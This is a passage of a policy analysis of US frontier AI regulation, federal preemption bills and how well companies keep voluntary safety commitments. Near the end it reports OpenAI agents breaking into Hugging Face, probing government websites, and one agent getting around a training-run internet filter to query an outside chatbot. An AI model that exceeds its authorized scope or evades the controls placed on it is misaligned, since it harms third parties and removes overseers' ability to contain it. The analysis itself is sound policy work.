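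A single episode could involve several violations, so the total fine might be higher. A company under commercial pressure might still rather pay than delay a release by a month. The lawsuit may be a better deterrent than the fine, because the attorney general would have to describe in public how the company broke its own safety promises.

California's attorney general has had this power since 1 January 2026, a year before the New York and Illinois laws take effect. Starting in 2028, Illinois's attorney general will also receive copies of the audit reports, which could make it easier to prove that a developer ignored its framework. Such proof would otherwise depend heavily on whistleblowers and on what the company disclosed.

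State statutes are fairly durable, though not permanent. New York's legislature replaced most of the RAISE Act nine months before it was due to take effect.

### The end of Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order was easier to undo. He had no AI safety statute to rely on, so section 4.2 of the order used the government's power to survey companies under the Defense Production Act. Willfully refusing to answer such a survey is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, so officials could compel developers to report, but they could not use this power to license models.

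In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. It had not adopted the rule when Biden left office.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did not need Congress's agreement. Three days later, he told agencies to review everything they had done under the order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his new policy. The order's reporting duty ended, and no comparable federal duty has replaced it.

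Some of the order's other products remained in place after it ended. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had created to do much of the testing work, was renamed CAISI. CSIS treats the new name as part of a wider retreat from the language of safety, but the testing has continued. NIST's voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI, which lists CBRN information as one of them, also remained, as did the DNA screening framework until the new policy replaced it.

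The compute threshold of 10^26 operations may outlast everything else the order produced, because three states have written it into statutes, which a president cannot revoke.

### Federal pressure without a statute

Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, set up the task force that challenges state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some funding from a federal broadband program, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order does not address catastrophic risk or give anyone the power to block a model.

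In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The agency argued that a law like Colorado's AI Act would be invalid where it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. The agency's theory looks weak when applied to the frontier laws, because no federal scheme on catastrophic risk exists for them to conflict with.

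By late November, no court had ruled on these theories, but the pressure may already have influenced Colorado. The Justice Department and xAI both sued over the state's 2024 law, which mainly concerned discrimination by automated systems, and the state replaced it with a weaker version before any ruling.

Utah's HB 286 was closer to catastrophic risk. It would have required the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In February, the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. The letter may not have been the only reason, but it shows that an administration can discourage a state law it has no power to override.

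### The bills in Congress

Congress can preempt state law, but it has been reluctant to do so without replacing it with federal rules. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Later proposals combine preemption with federal duties for developers.

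Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes duties much like California's, including publishing a safety framework. It also describes a definition of catastrophic risk that uses the same casualty and damage figures as the state laws. Large developers would also have to explain how they manage the risk that a model evades oversight during internal use.

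The draft's penalties of up to $1 million a day would be much heavier than the states'. A 30-day violation could cost $30 million, ten times New York's limit for a repeat violation. In return, the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said in a document that the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the standards. Roll Call points out that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

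The same two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and would again require large developers to publish frameworks on catastrophic risk (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). A Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for those frameworks, which would partly answer the complaint that California lets a developer write a framework with almost nothing in it.

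The official would also evaluate incident reports and license the independent verifiers that the largest developers would have to hire. None of these tasks would let the official block a release, although strict minimum requirements could make a reckless release unlawful.

Section 9(b) of the bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The three state frontier laws mostly cover those subjects. The word "new" might exempt existing laws, but a state could not safely rely on that reading. The bill would preserve general laws, rules for companies that deploy or use AI, and protections for minors.

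On 19 November, Trahan proposed a major change that she calls "floor preemption", under which the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that her version would also require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text.

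A federal floor is hard to apply when two laws are each stricter in a different way. Suppose the federal act required audits and allowed 15 days to report an incident, while New York required no audits but allowed only 72 hours. A court might strike down New York's law if it compared the two as a whole, but it would keep the 72-hour deadline if it compared them provision by provision.

Senators were negotiating a separate bill in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary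 might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

Ted Cruz, one of the three lead negotiators, said the talks concerned biological or nuclear threats. His description leaves out cyberattacks and loss of control, but the senators had published no text, so the final list of threats could be longer. The draft would also override state AI laws. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that the negotiators disagreed over how far to go.

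### Anthropic's draft

Politico reported on 16 October that Anthropic had been privately showing lawmakers its own draft bill. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent" risk above the casualty and damage thresholds in the state laws, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control.

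This list is shorter than California's, which also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that could guide someone through making a nerve agent would count as a catastrophic risk under California's definition, but the government could not use Anthropic's procedure to block it on that ground. The word "imminent" is also a serious limit, because before a model's release officials might be able to show that it could help a terrorist, but could rarely show that an attack was close.

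The suspension procedure is also narrow. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, which would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to suspend the model. No other federal agency could suspend it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that rule, because the federal government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Judicial review is still a reasonable protection against officials who might use a safety power to punish a company they dislike.

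According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the policy framework behind the draft would apply to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. The spending test would cover well-funded start-ups with no sales, which the state laws' revenue test misses.

Anthropic's draft bill would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

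| Proposal | Catastrophic risks covered | Strongest reported tool | State law displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 | None | Lawsuits and funding limits aimed at states | None by itself |
| Great American AI Act draft | Risks above the state casualty or damage figures; evasion of oversight | Liability of up to $1 million a day | Laws on model development, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Catastrophic risk, including developers' thresholds for it | Minimum standards and licensed verifiers | New duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports |
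| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's rewrite | Adds recursive self-improvement | Adds audits on that subject | Only less protective laws |
| Senate draft | Biological or nuclear threats, as Cruz described it | Government power to block a release | State AI laws, with the extent unsettled |
| Anthropic's draft | Biological weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of control | Suspension by a federal judge | Rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |

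The midterm elections changed the prospects for all of them. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so Trahan would have to reintroduce hers. Cruz and his fellow negotiator John Thune will lose the majority posts from which they could have advanced the Senate draft. But Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so a bill that Trump opposed would need many Republican votes.

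### One national rule or several

The industry argues mainly for consistency. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), wants a standard that companies can follow in all 50 states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his concern that conflicting definitions and duties would burden small businesses most. One of his examples was the conflict between laws that require age checks and laws that limit the personal data a company may keep.

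His argument is stronger for AI law in general than for catastrophic risk. The three frontier laws share almost the same definitions, and they exempt small companies from most duties. A large developer faces different reporting deadlines and Illinois's audits, but it could satisfy all three states by following the strictest rule on each subject.

The CCIA has also estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Of that, $561 billion is extra tax revenue the association expects from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on the association's assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws as a whole, so it gives little indication of the cost of three transparency laws that apply to a handful of developers.

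A better argument for a federal rule is that the federal government, unlike a state, has testers with classified knowledge of weapons and could order a release stopped nationwide. Even Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

Fiefia nevertheless opposes broad preemption, because states have acted while Congress has not. He and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act. They warned that technology companies would use the freeze in court to attack other state laws. The worry is plausible because, if a state required safety tests for chatbots that children use, a company could claim that the requirement really regulates how it develops its model.

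The pace of change is another reason to keep state rules. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said. Brad Carson of ARI objected that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a federal ceiling, so states could not respond to new dangers. CSIS argues that letting states experiment could speed up national legislation, since Congress can copy what works.

Alan Butler of EPIC wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts. That would give companies much of the consistency they want without lowering any standard, until a state went further than Congress. Schruers might then complain again of a patchwork of state laws, but the extra burden on companies would depend on how much the new law required beyond the federal one.

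The revocation of Executive Order 14110 is a reason for caution about a federal law that would bar states from regulating the risks it covers. A statute is much harder to repeal than an order, but an administration can still neglect to enforce it or write weak rules under it. If that happened, California could not step in with its own rules.

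## Whether companies keep voluntary commitments

Nobody can enforce the Seoul company pledge or the G7 code, whereas an attorney general can enforce a statute. Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories have published the safety frameworks they promised. Companies have been less reliable about their promises to stop work on a dangerous model. By mid-2026, four leading developers had weakened or dropped these promises, although OpenAI did pause some of its training that summer.

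### Who published a framework

Sixteen companies signed the commitments at Seoul and four joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The twelve that have published a framework are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists no published policy from the other two. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* still recorded no framework from Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai).

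The frameworks were due by the Paris summit of February 2025, and several appeared within days of it, so the pledge probably had some effect. But it didn't prompt all twelve. According to METR's *Published company policies*, Anthropic issued its first policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, and other companies soon did the same.

Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which would require it to give the AI Office a framework for any model with systemic risk. The AI Office could therefore hold a Mistral framework that the public has never seen.

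### Which dangers have thresholds

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project that relies on METR's tracker, reports that nearly all the published frameworks had triggers for CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities in April 2026. Coverage of loss of control is less consistent. Cohere expressly rejects autonomy, self-replication, radiological risks and nuclear risks as categories because it considers the research on them immature.

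The Future of Life Institute describes five of the frameworks in detail.

| Company | CBRN | Cyber offense | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Thresholds for known and for novel weapons | Thresholds in its legal compliance framework, but not in its Responsible Scaling Policy | Thresholds for sabotage and automated research |
| OpenAI | Thresholds for biological and chemical; nuclear and radiological only under study | Thresholds | Thresholds for AI self-improvement; long-range autonomy only under study |
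| Google DeepMind | Thresholds for uplift | Threshold for uplift | Thresholds for automated research, and one for stealth at a lower level of harm |
| Meta | Risk levels for chemical and biological, with no test scores disclosed; nuclear and radiological listed as emerging | Risk levels tied partly to benchmark scores | Risk levels tied to a two-step evaluation |
| xAI | Numerical threshold for biological and chemical | Named, with no capability threshold | Numerical threshold |

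The companies also set different thresholds for how severe an outcome must be. Anthropic's compliance framework sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and xAI's sets it at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 500 people and injured few others would exceed the first two thresholds but fall well short of OpenAI's. The Seoul pledge allows these differences because it never defined a severe risk.

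### Three attempts to score the companies

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, published the earliest score, its Seoul Commitment Tracker, in February 2025. It found that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had missed at least one component of the pledge. It also credited OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others with addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks, model autonomy and deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developer's goals. The finding about missed components gives little idea of how large the failures were, because it counts a company that missed one detail the same as a company that published nothing.

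Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored all twelve frameworks in a December 2025 study. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. One researcher scored the first three headings and another scored governance, then two more checked every score for consistency. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

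The median score was 18 percent. A company that copied its competitors' best provision on each criterion would have scored 54 percent, so a large part of the shortfall isn't due to gaps in the science. Companies scored lowest in areas that bear directly on catastrophic risk. Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and the median was 6 percent on processes for showing that a model would not escape control. All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. They did much better on describing who decides whether a model goes ahead, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50 percent.

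Stelling and colleagues scored only what the frameworks contain, against a deliberately ambitious benchmark, so these percentages don't measure how much of the Seoul pledge a company has kept. They acknowledge that a company could earn points for setting a capability threshold even if the threshold were too high to catch a dangerous model. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

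A company can write a good safety framework and still not follow it, as xAI did. In July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, although its draft framework had promised to share evaluation results. The draft set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded in cyber evaluations. xAI removed those thresholds from the final framework, published in August.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, uses more evidence in its index. It gave seven outside experts a file on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six areas. The file included public documents, news reports, benchmark results and survey answers from the five companies that replied. Each expert graded the areas they knew best, with no fixed weights, and the institute averaged the grades.

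| Company | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Safety framework grade, Future of Life Institute | Overall grade, same index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C (C+ in the index's text) |
| G42 | 24% | Not included | Not included |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Microsoft, Amazon | 18% each | Not included | Not included |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
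| NVIDIA | 16% | Not included | Not included |
| Magic, Naver, Cohere | 11%, 10%, 8% | Not included | Not included |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework; did not sign at Seoul | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | No framework; did not sign at Seoul | F | F |
| Mistral | No framework | F | F |

The overall grade is a poor measure of whether a company keeps its promises on catastrophic risk, because it also reflects privacy, watermarking and military contracts. Its indicators include whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, a policy that a careful developer might reject, and whether it answered the institute's own survey. The institute had to assume that official company reports were true. It also keeps each expert's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

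In the survey, Anthropic and Meta both claimed to have substantially implemented their frameworks, while OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. The reviewers found almost no independent review of any company's safety evaluations. Without it, neither study can show whether a company follows its framework or only describes it well.

### Reporting under the G7 code

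The G7 code had no reporting system until 7 February 2025, when the OECD launched one at the G7's request. Companies answer a standard questionnaire based on the code's eleven actions. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, pledged at the launch to take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025).

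The OECD's pages give different totals for the first round of reports. *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced reports from 19 organizations, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analyzed 20, and *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* later gave the number as 25. Late submissions may explain some of the difference. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all filed substantive reports, but Meta, xAI and Mistral filed none.

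These reports are weak evidence about CBRN testing. The abstract of Perset and Fialho Esposito's analysis covers risk identification, governance and content authentication, among other subjects, but reports no finding on CBRN testing. Any description of such tests would be the company's own, and the OECD publishes each answer in full without first reviewing or verifying it. A report can therefore show that a company is willing to discuss its testing in public, but not that the tests were any good.

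Reporting has since become more popular and less closely tied to frontier models. In May 2026, the OECD released a simpler version of the questionnaire, aimed especially at small and medium-sized businesses, and more than 50 organizations pledged to complete it. They included Mistral, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. The Paris transport operator RATP, the fashion retailer Zalando and a preparatory school also pledged, though these three are unlikely to train frontier models. Anthropic and Google were not on the list, but they may still report because the OECD accepts submissions at any time.

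A promise to stop training is a much better test of whether voluntary commitments change what frontier developers do than a promise to file a report. A developer that stops training can lose its lead over competitors, whereas filing a report takes a few weeks of staff time.

### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the oldest of the frameworks. The May 2025 version committed the company to pausing the training of more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Stelling and colleagues found that its language on models already in use was weaker. Version 3.0 (February 2026) removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

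A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones will build the most capable models, and the world may be no safer. But the Seoul pledge contains no exception for this case, and a pledge to pause has to hold under competition, because no company will stop if each waits for the others.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided their pledges. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets it adjust its safeguards in response to the risks of other companies' models if it publicly acknowledges doing so, does not increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remains more protective than the other companies. A reviewer for the institute's index thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option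 of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive supported the idea, but all three wanted competitors in several countries to stop at the same time.

In return, Anthropic's new policy requires the company to report every three to six months on the risks of its models and its reasons for continuing, with some outside review. Outsiders will therefore learn more about Anthropic's decisions, but they will have less basis for predicting them.

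Anthropic also showed restraint after dropping its pledge to pause, withholding Mythos from general release in April 2026 over cybersecurity concerns. Zhang presents this as an example of a safety framework at work, but that reading is doubtful because the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy issued that month has no threshold for cyber offense. Anthropic's compliance framework does have one, so the company may have been following that document, or it may simply have thought the model too dangerous to release. Either way, it accepted a large commercial cost without a pledge to pause, which makes it harder to attribute companies' restraint to their pledges.

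### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's framework was tested after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached "Critical" cyber capability, the framework's highest level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 18 August, it disclosed a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

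This is close to what the framework required. The April 2025 version requires extra safeguards during development for any model that OpenAI expects to reach the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it, and OpenAI may have to halt development until those safeguards are ready. The company confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing Astra two days later, restricting its most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Without a defined level, OpenAI might have found it easier to treat the intrusion as an isolated security problem and carry on.

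The next pause had less to do with thresholds. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around an internet filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. A week later, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

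OpenAI's framework has no capability threshold for a model that exceeds its authority, but it requires safeguards against misalignment once a model reaches the "High" level. The decision to shelve the release is therefore consistent with the framework, though a cautious company might have made the same decision without it.

These decisions were expensive, so they count against the claim that companies act on safety only when it costs them nothing. They are weaker evidence that the Seoul pledge works. OpenAI's agents had already attacked another company, the attack was public, and regulators and potential litigants had reason to take an interest, so any large company in that position would have been under pressure to stop. OpenAI also decided for itself when to resume. In September it said it would do so only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, a condition nobody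 outside the company could check.

### From pledge to law

Yoshua Bengio welcomed the pledge when the companies signed it at Seoul, but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures" (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*). That has partly happened. California now requires large developers to publish the kind of framework the signatories promised, and New York and Illinois soon will too. Legislators could write that duty quickly because examples already existed. On this view, the pledge was useful even though eight signatories ignored its central promise.

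The laws seem to have changed companies' safety frameworks in turn. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Anthropic's compliance framework repeats the casualty and damage figures in the California act and covers the four risks in the EU's Code, including cyberattacks and manipulation, which Anthropic's voluntary policy leaves out. The laws also impose duties where companies have made no commitments. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents, but California law already required it to report critical ones.

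xAI faced some criticism when it released Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had promised. Epoch AI estimates that the model is above California's compute threshold, so California law would have required a public report if xAI had released it after 1 January 2026. A large developer that failed to publish one would have risked a penalty.

The law would have done much less to preserve Anthropic's pledge to pause. Even if the pledge had been in the framework that California enforces, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing a new version and its reasons for the change. The attorney general would have had a case only if Anthropic had kept training in breach of the pledge before changing it. The pledge may not have been in that framework, since Anthropic had published its separate compliance document in December 2025, two months before the rewrite.

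Stelling and colleagues add that it remains legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. Discretionary wording makes this even harder to determine, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove a breach of it. Under xAI's framework, for example, the company "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

Companies may therefore act against their commercial interests in a crisis, but they mostly avoid promising in advance to do so. American legislators made the less demanding promises compulsory, such as publishing a framework and reporting test results. They left the most demanding one, to stop if no safeguard is good enough, to the companies. Of the texts that came after Seoul, only the EU's Code calls for signatories to keep that promise whatever their competitors do, and it still lets each company judge whether the risk is acceptable.
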